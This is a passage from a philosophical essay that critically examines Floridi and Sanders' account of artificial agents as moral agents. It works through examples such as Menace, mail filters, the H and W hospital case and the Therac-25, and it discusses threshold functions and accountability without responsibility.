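In Floridi's account, Menace plays O and moves first. It has 304 matchboxes, one for each position in which it may have to choose a move. Positions that are rotations or reflections of one another share a box, so the empty board offers three openings (a corner, an edge or the centre) instead of nine. Each colour of bead in a box stands for a different legal move from that position. A human operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and marks the corresponding square. The operator follows written instructions and makes no decisions about the game.

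Menace learns after each game. If it loses, the operator removes the bead for each move it made. If it draws, the operator returns each of those beads with one more of the same colour. If it wins, the operator returns each bead with three more.

Suppose that the box for the empty board starts with two beads for each of the three openings, and that Menace opens in a corner. The result of the game affects its chance of opening in a corner next time:

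| Result | Corner beads | All beads in the box | Chance of a corner opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the game | 2 | 6 | 1/3 |
| win | 5 | 9 | 5/9 |
| draw | 3 | 7 | 3/7 |
| loss | 1 | 5 | 1/5 |

If *k* of the *n* beads in a box stand for the move Menace made, the chance of its making that move again goes from *k*/*n* to (*k* + 3)/(*n* + 3) after a win, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) after a draw and (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) after a loss. Each box keeps a running tally, so a win and a loss with the corner opening, in either order, leave four corner beads out of eight. But if the first two games both open in a corner and end in defeat, no corner beads remain, and Menace never opens there again. The operator removes a bead for every move in a lost game, including the good ones, so Menace could lose a sound opening through bad luck later in the game.

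Menace became good at the game. When Michie played against it, it was drawing consistently after the twentieth game. He then used unsound moves to try to trap it, which worked until it learned to deal with those too, and he gave up after losing eight games out of ten. Floridi's claim that after enough games it becomes impossible for Menace to make a losing move is too strong, because a bad move gains beads whenever the opponent fails to punish it.

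### Menace at three levels

Floridi describes Menace at three levels and reaches a different verdict when the observer sees a whole tournament but not the boxes.

| What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a single game | yes | yes | no | no |
| a tournament | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| a tournament, the boxes and the instructions | yes | yes | no | no |

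In a single game, the observables are the board at each turn and the result. Menace is interactive because its input is the board after X's move and its output is the board after its reply. Floridi counts it as autonomous and points out that its choice of move appears nondeterministic. But someone who observes only one game has no other game to compare it with, and so no evidence that Menace's way of choosing has changed.

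A tournament provides that evidence. Suppose a spectator sees a mixture of openings at first and then ten corner openings in a row. If the chance of a corner were still one in three, the chance that any given ten games would all open that way would be about one in 59,000. The spectator can reasonably conclude that the results of earlier games have changed the rule by which Menace chooses its moves, and so at this level Menace is an agent.

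With the boxes open and the instructions on the table, the rule no longer seems to change. Write *c* for the contents of all the boxes, and *c*(*b*, *m*) for the number of beads that stand for move *m* in the box for position *b*. The chance that Menace plays *m* is

P(*m* | *b*, *c*) = *c*(*b*, *m*) / (total number of beads in the box for *b*)

This formula holds in every game. Only *c* changes, and *c* is now part of the observable state, which the operator updates by following fixed instructions. The change from 1/3 to 5/9 comes from applying the same formula first to a box of six beads and then to a box of nine. Floridi concludes that Menace is not adaptable at this level, even though the draw is still random.

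The same step works for any system whose rules change in a regular way. If an observer treats whatever determines the current rules as part of the system's state, the state becomes larger and a fixed rule governs how it changes. In principle, an observer could do this with Alice, if anyone knew the law by which experience changes her habits.

This verdict conflicts with a remark Floridi makes when he introduces the criteria. He says that if an agent stores its rules in its internal state, and the level of abstraction makes them visible, then adaptability may follow from interactivity and autonomy. Presumably he means that interaction can change the state, and therefore the rules stored in it. Menace with its boxes open is such a system, yet he says it is not adaptable.

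"The transition rule" can mean either the bead counts, a rule for choosing moves that changes from game to game, or the written instructions, a fixed rule for drawing beads and updating the counts. Both are visible when the boxes are open, so listing the observables does not settle whether Menace adapts. Somebody still has to decide which of the two is its transition rule.

Whether Menace is adaptable at the level of the tournament depends on a similar decision about what counts as its state. A spectator who knows the starting contents and the instructions can work out every bead count from the record of past games, without opening a box. If that record is part of Menace's state, then its next move depends on its state by a fixed rule, and it isn't adaptable at this level either. Its rule changes only if its state is just the current board. That is a natural way to describe a game of noughts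 and crosses, but it is an extra choice that Floridi does not state.

Floridi treats the way Menace adapts as typical of machine learning, including dictation software that learns its user's voice. He also thinks the question of artificial agents became more pressing once companies hid their code from users. The level with the boxes open suited early software, whose code any user could read. For software with hidden code, he thinks the appropriate level leaves out the code, as the tournament level does, and a program that learns is an agent at that level.

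The history explains why people came to use that level, but a user can adopt it even with access to the code. A programmer who knows every line can still describe a program by its inputs and outputs alone, and will then reach the same conclusion as the user.

### Filters, thermostats, paint and companies

Floridi gives the mail filter as an everyday example of an agent. His level of abstraction includes all incoming and filtered mail, but leaves out the algorithm that adjusts the filter to its user's preferences. The filter is interactive, since messages go in and come out sorted. It is also adaptable, because it stops letting newsletters through after its user has thrown away enough of them.

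He does not explain what makes the filter autonomous. A filter that acts only when a message arrives or its user corrects it never changes state unprompted. It would pass the autonomy test if it also did something by itself, such as retraining every night on the day's mail. Otherwise it passes only a looser test, which counts a system as autonomous if the observed input does not determine what it does next. The filter passes this looser test because it may send the same newsletter to the inbox in March and to the bin in June. Menace also passes it, because it makes random draws.

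Under the looser test, however, adaptable systems would also be autonomous. If a system's rules change and the observer cannot see them, the same input will sooner or later lead to different results. The table could then have no row for things that are adaptable but not autonomous, which is where the thermostat appears.

Floridi also considers an observer who sees only a thermostat's colour. If the colour changes in response to something unobserved in the room, the thermostat appears autonomous. If the observer starts recording what changes in the room, the thermostat becomes interactive but stops being autonomous. To be an agent, a thermostat would have to be autonomous and able to regulate its own criteria for operation, perhaps through a software controller. Floridi calls such a device futuristic, but his footnote cites a 2011 newspaper review of the Nest, a learning thermostat.

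SmartPaint is a coating for structures such as bridges. When vibrations that may lead to fractures appear in the structure, the paint's electrical properties change, so engineers who measure them know that the structure needs maintenance. Floridi again describes three levels:

- An observer who sees only the electrical properties finds the paint autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable.
- An observer who also sees the data about the structure finds that it is an agent.
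- An observer who also has a model of how the paint works sees that the input directly determines the changes, and the paint is no longer an agent.

The verdict at the middle level is doubtful. Floridi justifies it by saying that the paint "adapts its state" to the input, but changing state in response to input is interactivity, and adaptability requires a change of rule. Nothing in the description suggests that the paint reacts to the tenth tremor differently from the first. The verdict is also hard to reconcile with the coloured thermostat. In both cases an observer begins with changes that have no visible cause and then adds the cause to the level. This removes the thermostat's autonomy, yet the paint remains autonomous and becomes an agent.

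Companies and other organisations are a better fit. At an appropriate level, Floridi says, an organisation interacts with its employees, its own departments and other organisations, makes changes it determines internally, and adapts its decision-making strategies. For example, a retailer might close its worst shops after a review no outsider asked for, and after a bad year it might change how it decides which shops to close.

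The level of abstraction also has to specify who is part of the organisation. Floridi lists employees among the things an organisation interacts with, which puts them at least partly in its environment. If the directors are also outside the organisation, their votes are inputs, and the decision to close the shops is a response to those votes. If the directors are inside, the same decision is an internal transition. The company's autonomy therefore depends on whether the level treats the directors as part of the company.

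### When observing more removes agency

Observing more can also count in favour of agency. A rock that seems inert over half a minute is interactive over centuries, and Menace becomes adaptable when the observer watches a tournament instead of one game. Additional observables can remove agency in two ways. If they include an outside cause for a change that seemed to come from within, the change becomes a response and the system may lose its autonomy, as the coloured thermostat did. If they include whatever stores the system's rules, a change of rule becomes a change of state and the system is no longer adaptable, as with Menace's open matchboxes.

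Interactivity is harder to refute than the other two because the observer has seen it happen. Once the filter's incoming and outgoing mail are on record, no further detail will show that it never received or sorted any. Autonomy is partly a claim that no input prompted the change, and adaptability, as Floridi treats it in the case of Menace, requires that no fixed rule is visible behind the changing one. Further observables could refute either claim by revealing such an input or rule.

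A system therefore tends to count as an agent in this sense at a level of abstraction detailed enough to show it responding and learning, but not detailed enough to show how it does so. The user of a mail filter normally sees it at such a level, while an engineer who has to repair it needs a more detailed one. Floridi accepts that they will reach different conclusions about whether the filter is an agent. He says that people always choose a level for a reason, and that they have to justify that reason.

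## How an agent becomes a moral agent without a mind

The three tests don't involve right and wrong, so Floridi and Sanders add one principle to get from agents to moral agents. An action is morally qualifiable if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of morally qualifiable action. The mail filter qualifies because it can cause somebody to lose a job, but Menace does not as long as it only plays noughts and crosses against a researcher who doesn't mind losing.

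Floridi describes the principle as "very minimalist" and as neither consequentialist nor intentionalist. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, and intentionalists judge them by the intentions or principles behind them. The principle is compatible with both views because it determines only which agents can be morally evaluated, not how to evaluate them. Suppose a swimmer drowns despite a brave rescue attempt. One person may admire the rescuer and another may think that only the death counts, but both can accept that the rescuer is a moral agent.

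This neutrality has a limit, because the principle still depends on what an action can cause. A strict Kantian, for whom moral evil lies in the will, would say that a filter can cause misfortune but no moral evil. In 2001, Floridi and Sanders themselves reserved "moral evil" for the evil that responsible agents do, which also excludes anything an artificial agent does. So the principle needs a wider sense of moral good and evil that includes any benefit or damage that matters morally, whatever produced it. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi supplies one: an action causes good if it decreases entropy in the infosphere and evil if it increases it. A reader can substitute another measure, such as harm to people and animals.

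### H and W

To show that artificial agents can satisfy the principle, Floridi imagines watching a hospital through a security camera. The level of abstraction includes whatever shows how interactive, autonomous and adaptable each system is. Two of the systems, H and W, attend to a patient. Both record facts about her health, make flexible decisions that change the temperature around her, and revise their procedures based on which treatments worked or failed. Then H kills the patient and W cures her, presumably in separate versions of the story.

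One of the two is a human being and the other is artificial, and Floridi asks whether the reader can tell which is which. The initials may hint at a human killer and a healing "webbot", his word for programs like the mail filter, but nothing on camera settles it. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. At the hospital level, H and W both pass the three tests, so both are agents.
2. An agent is a moral agent if it is capable of action that can cause moral good or evil.
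3. H kills the patient, which is an evil, and W cures her, which is a good.
4. Nothing at the hospital level shows which of them is human.
5. The hospital level leaves out nothing that matters to whether something is a moral agent.
6. Therefore H and W are both moral agents, including the artificial one.

Floridi says he cannot say definitely whether H and W are moral agents until they become involved in some moral action. Strictly, the principle requires only the capability for such action, so the killing and the cure are evidence that H and W have it. A filter that has never lost an important message is already a moral agent if it could lose one.

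The argument depends most on its fifth premise, that the level of abstraction leaves out nothing relevant. A genuine banknote and a good forgery may look the same in a photograph, but the forgery is not money, because a note is genuine by virtue of where it came from, and the photograph doesn't record that. Likewise, a level of abstraction at which H and W look the same may leave out what matters. The principle itself also depends on this premise, because if moral agency required understanding, for example, being an agent that can cause good or evil would not be enough.

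The guessing game therefore adds less than it seems to. Anyone who accepts the principle should count the artificial one as a moral agent even if it is plainly artificial, and anyone who rejects the principle learns only that the difference isn't visible on camera. It may be visible at a finer level. As Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf point out in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a designer who can see that a program runs on a table it cannot modify can tell it from a human being. The story of H and W gives no reason to prefer the camera's view to the designer's.

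Floridi gives one reason for his choice of level, which is that it has to allow Alice, his ordinary human being, to count as a moral agent. But a level that also included her beliefs and intentions would allow that too. He also tells the reader more than a camera could record, such as that neither H nor W was merely following orders and that both could have acted differently, which a viewer could only infer from what they did.

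Floridi expects opponents to argue that his level of abstraction must be inadequate because it makes artificial agents moral agents, which they find unacceptable. He replies that they first have to show why this conclusion is unacceptable, and he considers four reasons they might give: artificial agents have no goals, no intentional states and no freedom, and nobody can hold them responsible. He thinks only the objection about responsibility is strong, and it depends on whether an agent can be accountable without being responsible. His demand for reasons is fair, but it applies to him as well, since he accepts that whoever adopts a level has to justify the purpose behind it.

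### Goals

The objection that artificial agents have no goals looks weak, since a chess program plays to win and a delivery robot heads for an address. Floridi replies that he could have added goal-directed behaviour to the level of abstraction in the hospital example. Both H and W would have shown it, so the reader still could not have told which was human. He leaves it out to keep the level simple and applicable to groups and institutions, where good or harm may come from many small interactions that no one directs.

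The reply succeeds if having a goal means behaving in a way that tends towards some result and corrects for obstacles. Floridi and Sanders included the pursuit of goals in their 2001 definition of autonomy, and they still counted programs and robots as autonomous. So they did not need to drop goals to count programs as agents.

However, an opponent might mean something more by a goal, such as a result that the agent understands and cares about. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri give the example of a system that helps to choose job applicants or diagnose patients. They argue that its decisions may have serious moral consequences, but that it only processes data and does not understand justice or harm. Adding goal-directed behaviour to the level of abstraction would not answer this objection, which is about the system's lack of intentional states.

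### Intentional states

An intentional state is a state of mind about something, such as the belief that a patient is asleep or the wish that she recover. The objection is that a moral agent must mean or want to do what it does, and be aware of doing it, but the description at the hospital level includes no such states.

Floridi replies that this presupposes privileged access to the agent's mind. An observer would need either a God's-eye view or the kind of direct inner awareness Descartes relied on. Floridi grants that such access is possible in theory but says nobody can easily guarantee it in practice. Stating a level of abstraction limits the analysis to what is observable and keeps out "psychological speculation".

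This reply fails, because a property can be hard to verify and still be relevant. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri point out that people never directly experience one another's pain, yet pain has a fundamental place in moral judgement. People can also find out about intentions without a God's-eye view. To tell a murder from an accident, a court looks at what the defendant bought, wrote and said beforehand. It can get the answer wrong, but it is doing more than speculating. Floridi's own definitions also count against him, because if a level can include whether a program will ever stop running, it can include an intention too.

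Floridi has a better reply, which gives intentions a role instead of dismissing them as unknowable. An agent can take part in what he calls the moral game without meaning to or knowing that it does. Its intentions matter only at a second stage, when people ask whether it is responsible for what it did. But this reply works only if being the source of good or evil is a moral status in its own right, before any question of responsibility comes up.

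Floridi argues that a consequentialist would count human beings as moral agents even if they were described as zombies, with no feelings, knowledge or other mental states, because they would still raise or lower well-being. He calls this rather uncontroversial, but Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri hold that utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists all presuppose that moral agents have minds, though they disagree about which actions are right. A utilitarian can say that a zombie lowers well-being, as a drought does, without calling either a moral agent. Floridi could answer that the zombie passes the three tests and the drought does not, but that assumes passing the tests is enough, which is the point in dispute.

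Some philosophers would object earlier, to the word "action". Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, treats actions as intentional and distinguishes them from other behaviour. On that view, something without intentional states performs no actions, so the principle doesn't apply to it.

### Freedom

Floridi answers the objection that artificial agents are not free by saying that they are free in the sense of being nondeterministic, as people are. He thinks this is enough for his purposes and lets him avoid the debate about determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens. He also says that artificial agents meet the usual practical condition for freedom. In his view, they would have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and they could have chosen differently because they take in information and pass the three tests.

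Nondeterminism is too easy to achieve. It usually comes from what a level of abstraction leaves out, so the same filter can be nondeterministic to its user and deterministic to its programmer. It would be odd if a company could give its software freedom by hiding the code. Real randomness is not much better. Menace draws its beads by chance, but a lottery machine also draws its balls by chance, and a person whose arm moved at random would have less control over it.

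The practical condition is more promising, since many philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism have defined freedom in a similar way. Suppose the filter deletes any message with a junk score above 0.9, and it gave the job offer 0.93. It would have delivered the message if the score had been 0.85. And the score would have been lower if the user had restored a few similar messages from the bin the month before. So the filter meets both parts of the condition, provided that "choosing" just means producing one output instead of another.

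If choosing means only selecting one action over another, even a vending machine meets the condition, since it would have dropped a different snack if it had selected a different one. The vending machine lacks adaptability, because experience can't change how it selects. But adaptability is already one of the three tests, so the condition adds nothing to them. If choosing means weighing reasons, Floridi has assumed that the filter has the sort of mind his opponents say it lacks.

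The claim is also hard to reconcile with Floridi and Sanders' 2001 comparison of artificial creatures to pets, which cannot be morally responsible because they do not have enough intentionality, intelligence or freedom. The two statements are compatible if responsibility requires more freedom than moral agency does. But according to the abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, a moral agent need not exhibit free will, so Floridi did not need to argue that artificial agents are free. He could have said that freedom matters only when people ask about responsibility, as he said of intentions. That reply would have been stronger than the one he gave, though it too depends on separating accountability from responsibility.

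### When is a moral agent good?

H and W are both moral agents, although one killed the patient and the other cured her. To say which agents are good, Floridi and Sanders use a threshold function, which takes the values of all the observables at a level and returns a single value. People agree beforehand on a limit that this value must not exceed, called the tolerance. If *o*(*t*) stands for the values of the observables at time *t*, *f* for the threshold function and *k* for the tolerance, an agent is morally good at that level when

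*f*(*o*(*t*)) ≤ *k* at every time *t*

The abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* counts an agent as evil if any of its actions violates the threshold. Floridi's 2014 restatement, *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, instead calls an agent evil insofar as its actions violate the threshold, which allows for degrees of evil.

For the mail filter, the value could be the percentage of messages it handles wrongly. If 1,000 messages arrive in a month and the filter makes 12 mistakes, its error rate is 1.2 percent. The filter is then good if the tolerance is 2 percent and evil if the tolerance is 1 percent.

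By the rule of 2001, the same filter is evil however few mistakes it makes, because an action is evil if it can lead from even one state to a worse one. Floridi and Sanders (1999) had already applied this idea to mail in *Entropy as Evil in Information Ethics*. Their example, *Webbot*, describes the filter's state by two sets, *in* for the messages it has received and *out* for those it has passed on to the user. The predicate pass(*d*) is true of a message *d* that ought to reach the user. The set of errors is then

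*E* = {*d* ∈ *in* : pass(*d*) and *d* ∉ *out*} ∪ {*d* ∈ *in* : not pass(*d*) and *d* ∈ *out*}

The first part contains the wanted messages that the filter held back, and the second contains the unwanted ones it let through. A filter that works correctly keeps *E* empty. The filter does evil whenever the number of messages in *E* goes up, so the first of the 12 mistakes would be enough. Floridi later calls a fixed percentage a more realistic criterion for a filter that keeps adapting. He is right, since a program that learns from its user's corrections has to make some mistakes for the user to correct.

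But an error rate has to be measured over some period, and the requirement that the limit hold at *every* time makes this awkward. If the count starts with the first message and the tolerance is 2 percent, the filter cannot make any mistake before its fiftieth message, because one error in fewer than fifty messages exceeds the limit. Such an early error would make it evil even if it finished the month at 1.2 percent. Judging it only on complete batches of 1,000 messages would solve the problem, but somebody has to choose the batch size. Floridi and Sanders had noticed a similar difficulty in 2001 with the idea that an agent is evil if most of its actions are. Since there may be no end to an agent's actions, they wrote, "most" makes sense only within a stated time and scope or as a prediction.

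### What the formula leaves to people

Floridi says that for artificial agents a formula gives the threshold function, while human beings use ethical judgement to set the tolerance, but he does not say which human beings. The company that sells the filter may accept a tolerance of 2 percent, and so may a user who receives mostly newsletters. Someone waiting to hear about a job may want a much lower one. The people who send the messages also have something to lose, but they may have no say, because the definition requires only that somebody agree on the tolerance in advance.

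The formula involves ethical judgement too. A plain count of errors gives a deleted job offer the same weight as an advertisement that slips through. Suppose that 3 of the 12 mistakes were wanted messages that the filter deleted, and the other 9 were junk that it delivered. If each deletion counts ten times as much as a piece of delivered junk, the score is

(3 × 10 + 9 × 1) / 1,000 = 3.9 percent

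The filter is now evil, even though the mail and the 2 percent tolerance haven't changed. The definition allows weights like these but gives no guidance on choosing them.

*Webbot* also offers a way to compare states without counting errors. One state is at least as bad as another if it contains all of the other's errors. This avoids treating a lost job offer and an unwanted advertisement as equally bad, but only by not comparing them. If one filter's only mistake was to delete the offer and another's was to deliver the advertisement, neither counts as worse.

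Someone also has to decide which messages should get through, and an advertiser and a user will often disagree. Floridi and Sanders acknowledged this dependence on people's judgment elsewhere in their 1999 paper, *Entropy-based Information Ethics*. They write that the contents of cyberspace are objective but that people's evaluation of them is naturally subjective. The same person may be a proper recipient of an email in one situation and an eavesdropper in another. They add that without a prior view of what is good and bad, the notion of entropy risks becoming circular.

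A filter can count as good overall and still be accountable as the source of the loss when it deletes the job offer, just as a good doctor can make a harmful mistake. The tolerance is a standard for judging the agent's record, and it does not make the individual loss any less of an evil.

### Thermostats, games and companies

For the futuristic hospital thermostat, the value is the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being, which Floridi treats as points in a space with finitely many dimensions. If one dimension is body temperature and another is pulse, somebody has to decide how many extra heartbeats a minute are as bad as one degree of fever. Cause is also a problem, because a patient with an infection may drift outside the tolerance however well the thermostat runs the heater. The thermostat would then no longer count as good because of harm it did not cause, which fits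 badly with an account that bases accountability on being the source.

Floridi admits that the Menace example needs a little contrivance. He imagines Menace as the hidden opponent in a commercial computer game. If it still loses after a reasonable period of learning, people will beat it too easily, the game may fail in the market, and players may think they are better than they are. Let *T*(*M*) be the number of games after which Menace, starting from state *M*, never loses again, and let *T*₀(*M*) be the largest number its makers will accept. Menace is ethical if *T*(*M*) ≤ *T*₀(*M*). Floridi calls *T*₀ the threshold function, but his own definitions make *T* the function and *T*₀ the tolerance. No tournament could confirm that Menace will never lose again, since it might lose the next game.

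Companies have thresholds that nobody has yet quantified, such as equal opportunity for employees, good value for customers and honesty towards other firms. Floridi doubts that mathematics can capture everything relevant about a human being. Followers of Hobbes expect that science will one day model a person as an automaton, while their critics think this is impossible in principle. Floridi thinks thresholds for moral agents in general are probably only partly quantifiable, and that people usually settle them by some form of consensus.

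In every worked example, Floridi and Sanders judge agents by their behaviour and its results. They have to, because a threshold function can use only the observables at its level of abstraction, and the levels they use leave out intentions. So although the principle that picks out moral agents is neutral between consequentialists and intentionalists, the thresholds are not. An intentionalist who wants to know whether H meant to kill the patient would have to add an observable for intention.

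## Accountability without responsibility

People don't blame a mail filter for deleting a job offer. Floridi agrees that it would be ridiculous to praise, blame or accuse a program. Opponents conclude from this that a program cannot be a moral agent, since people must be able to hold a moral agent responsible. Floridi takes this objection more seriously than any other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions for moral responsibility that most accounts share. The person must have helped cause the outcome, been able to consider the possible consequences, and acted freely. Accountability in Floridi and Sanders' sense requires only something like the first condition.

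Floridi points out that blame can be misplaced because it is unfair or because it makes no sense. Blaming a nurse for giving the wrong drug is unfair if somebody else mislabelled the bottle, although people can blame nurses for other things. Blaming the bottle makes no sense. The objection is that blaming a program makes no sense either. If so, passing the three tests is not enough for moral agency, and a moral agent must also be something that people could in principle put on trial. Human beings would meet this fourth condition, while programs would be mere causes.

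### Finding the source and judging it

Floridi's opponents object that calling something a moral agent is empty if nobody can go on to judge it. One could reply that this confuses finding out who did something with judging them for it. A detective who works out who fired a gun, for example, has not yet shown that it was murder. Floridi thinks this reply is too quick, because his opponents understand the difference.

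Floridi answers that his critics wrongly reduce all talk of what ought to happen to the question of who is responsible, which he calls a "juridical fallacy". People also correct those who do harm and encourage those who do good without deciding whether they deserve blame or praise, and to do this they need to identify the sources of good and evil. He adds that the vocabulary of responsibility developed to serve human purposes such as education and religion. It sounds odd when applied to a program, but that oddness is little evidence of whether the program is the source of an evil.

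Floridi also tries to explain why his opponents make this mistake. Suppose an agent *a* performs an action *b*, and other people then judge *a* responsible for *b*. Their judgement is itself an action, *c*, and *a* is its patient, meaning the one acted on. In his view, his opponents ask whether *a* can be the patient of *c* instead of whether *a* was the agent of *b*.

The distinction is sound, but it does not refute the objection. A court delivers a verdict on a defendant, but it reaches that verdict by looking at the original act and asking what the defendant knew and meant. The capacities that make a verdict appropriate may be the same ones that made the defendant a moral agent. To show that they are different, Floridi needs examples of moral agents that are not responsible, and he gives three.

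### Small children, rescue dogs and Oedipus

Parents correct small children long before the children can fairly be held responsible. If a two-year-old bites her brother, a good parent tells her it was wrong. Floridi takes this to show that the parent identifies her as the moral source of the bite, although she is not yet a responsible agent.

But a six-month-old might pull at a tablecloth and spill hot tea on her brother. By Floridi and Sanders' account, she is as much a moral agent as the two-year-old, because she interacts with her surroundings, moves without prompting, learns from experience and has caused harm. Yet her parents would move the teapot rather than tell her that she did wrong. The two-year-old, unlike the baby, is beginning to understand that biting hurts and that she must not do it. Moral correction therefore seems to begin when a child starts to understand, not when she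 first causes harm. The example of children shows that moral agency may develop before full responsibility, but not that it can exist without understanding.

Floridi anticipates the reply that children are a special case because they will become responsible later, so he turns to search-and-rescue dogs. A dog that finds a hiker buried in snow helps save a life, and people praise and reward it. The search is a game to the dog, and nobody thinks it morally responsible. Floridi concludes that the dog is still a moral agent because it is the source of a morally good action.

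The rescue dog is the best of the three examples and the closest to the mail filter. It will never grow into a responsible adult, but it is more than a tool. Its handler did not know where the hiker was, and any explanation of the rescue has to include what the dog did.

However, the same dog would play the same game for a secret police force hunting a dissident. Floridi could accept that the dog would then be a source of evil. His opponents could reply that the two searches differ morally in what the handlers want and what happens to the person found, and that the dog's behaviour is itself neither moral nor immoral. Both sides can agree that the dog is an agent and that its actions matter morally. The example cannot settle their disagreement about whether this makes the dog a moral agent.

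Delon's *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (2024) begins with the more usual distinction between agents and moral agents. Children in a playground are agents, and dogs in a park may be agents of some sort who play by tacit rules. But only moral agents are open to moral responsibility and to reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude.

Floridi's third example is Oedipus, who in Greek legend tries to escape a prophecy that he will kill his father and marry his mother. He does both unknowingly, because the couple who raised him are not his birth parents. Floridi calls him a moral agent without responsibility, and defines the tragic as the tension between Oedipus not being responsible for the evil and still being accountable as its source.

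The objection requires only that people could in principle put a moral agent on trial, not that the agent be guilty of everything it does, so the example of Oedipus does not answer it. Oedipus could stand trial, and a court might acquit him of knowingly killing his father but still convict him of killing a stranger in a quarrel on the road. Blaming him for the parricide would be unfair, but not senseless in the way that blaming a bottle is.

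The case of Oedipus shows that being the source of something terrible can matter even when one is not at fault. A careful driver who kills a child who runs into the road is in a different position from a passer-by who saw it happen, and most people would find it strange if she felt no different from the passer-by. But having caused the death matters to the driver because she knows what happened and cares about it, whereas a filter does not know or care what it has caused.

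All three examples also involve creatures with minds. Even the dog sees, smells and wants its reward. The examples could show at most that moral agency does not require responsibility, but *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* also claims that it does not require mental states. Floridi and Sanders have to rely on their other arguments for that claim.

### Repair, isolation and deletion

If programs can be accountable for evil, people need a way to deal with those that cause it. Floridi models the options on how societies censure people.

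| Censure of people | Censure of programs |
|---|---|
| mild social disapproval, to monitor and change behaviour | monitoring and modification |
| isolation | removal to a disconnected part of the infosphere |
| capital punishment | deletion without a backup |

The user of the mail filter could retrain it, disconnect it from the inbox while somebody examines it, or delete it along with everything it has learned. Floridi notes that antivirus programs similarly let users repair, quarantine or delete an infected file. He also suggests that societies may eventually need agencies to police artificial agents, as they formed police forces and courts when human dealings became more complex.

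He does not regard any of this as punishment. He says re-engineering a program is no more a punishment than building up a river's banks to prevent a flood. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't help his case, because a river is not a moral agent on his own account. An infected file need not be an agent at all. If people can repair, isolate and remove things that are not moral agents, they can do the same to the filter without deciding whether it is a moral agent.

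Floridi could have made more of adaptability. The user of a filter can correct it by restoring a message from the bin, without seeing its code, whereas people have to build something to control a river. This is a little like how people correct one another, and it gives a practical reason to distinguish learning agents from other sources of harm. But it does not make the correction moral, since Menace's operator also corrected it after every lost game of noughts and crosses, when no good or evil was at stake.

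Deletion is also less final for a program than execution is for a person. The supplier can install a fresh copy of the filter within minutes, and a million other users may have copies that apply the same learning rule to different mail. Deleting one copy destroys only what that copy learned from its user. If the learning rule is at fault, the supplier has to correct it in every copy.

Floridi also considers whether a professional code of ethics could apply to programs. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing, adopted a code in 1992 with 24 imperatives: eight general moral rules, eight more specific professional ones, six for leaders of organisations, and two about complying with the code. Floridi thinks the eight general rules all make sense for artificial agents and could form part of their specifications. He says the same of the professional rules, except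 the one about improving public understanding of computing.

Some of the rules translate well to software. An engineer can turn "avoid harm to others" into limits on what a program may do. But Floridi also accepts a professional rule to honour contracts, agreements and assigned responsibilities. A mail filter has never agreed to anything, and Floridi denies that it can be responsible. The engineer could instead require the filter to do what the contract specifies, but the people who signed the contract would still be the ones honouring it.

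Floridi compares such a code to the Elo system for rating chess players, which works the same way for people and programs. An Elo rating depends only on a player's results and the opponents' ratings, not on whether the player understands chess. A code of ethics differs because it is meant to guide those who read it. The two rules about compliance require members to uphold the code and treat violations as inconsistent with membership. Floridi notes that this would require a list of member agents, from which someone could remove offenders. Such a list is practical for programs, but a company would have to agree to the code on its program's behalf.

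### When nobody is to blame

Floridi claims that separating accountability from responsibility has practical benefits. People would feel less need to find a human culprit no matter what, since they could accept that an evil sometimes has a source other than a person or group. They could also try to prevent harm for which nobody is responsible. What he calls the "standard limiting view" would no longer hold back developers of artificial agents.

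The pressure to find a culprit can lead people to blame whoever was nearest. But people can admit that nobody is to blame without recognising a new class of moral agents, as they already do when lightning burns down a house. Floridi's account also leaves open how long people should look for a responsible person before giving up.

Searching for the people responsible can be worthwhile even when it does not identify a single culprit. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses over two years, contributing to three deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the case and found it hard to blame any single person. They found software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and exaggerated claims about the machine's reliability. One operator had grown so used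 to the machine's cryptic error messages that she ignored them. The people involved had also failed to investigate accident reports properly.

The Therac-25 would not count as an agent on Floridi and Sanders' account unless its software could learn, but the same lesson would apply to a machine that could. Repairing the program would have been necessary but not enough, because the operator would still have ignored messages and the accident reports would still have gone without proper follow-up. Floridi and Sanders do not say that investigators should stop at the program. But if the benefit of their account is that people can stop looking for a responsible person sooner, they may also learn less from the search.

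### Being the source and having to answer

Scholars mostly use "accountability" in its everyday sense, not in Floridi and Sanders'. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, by Williams, Cloete and colleagues, finds that conceptions of accountability differ in many ways but seem to share a core of answerability, the need to explain or give an account.

Floridi later adopted this meaning. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) defines accountability as a relation between an agent and a forum, such as a court or an electorate. The agent has to justify its conduct to the forum, which asks questions and passes judgement. This requires the forum to be able to limit the agent's power, and the agent to submit to the forum's questions and recognise its authority, which a mail filter cannot do. In the case of artificial intelligence, the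 paper says, accountability generally concerns the expectation that designers, developers and deployers will comply with standards and laws.

They still say that one can be accountable without being morally responsible. One of their examples is strict liability, a legal rule that makes people liable for damage even if nobody proves that they were at fault. But the meaning of "accountable" has changed since 2004, from being the source of something to being answerable for it. Either can be true without the other. A filter can be the source of a loss without being able to answer for it, and a government minister may have to answer for a mistake that somebody else made.

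Floridi may define "accountable" as he likes, but he does not always keep to his definition. He writes that information ethics asks whom to hold morally accountable when somebody behaves unacceptably, and he answers that it is any agent that causes good or evil. Holding someone accountable normally means demanding an explanation or some kind of amends. His answer identifies only the source of the harm, so the reader still doesn't know who should explain the lost job offer or put it right.

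Himma's objection would remain even if Floridi and Sanders chose another word. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, he distinguishes agents, which perform acts, from moral agents. He counts dogs as agents but not as rational ones, because they cannot deliberate about reasons. He then argues that the idea of being accountable is part of the idea of moral agency:

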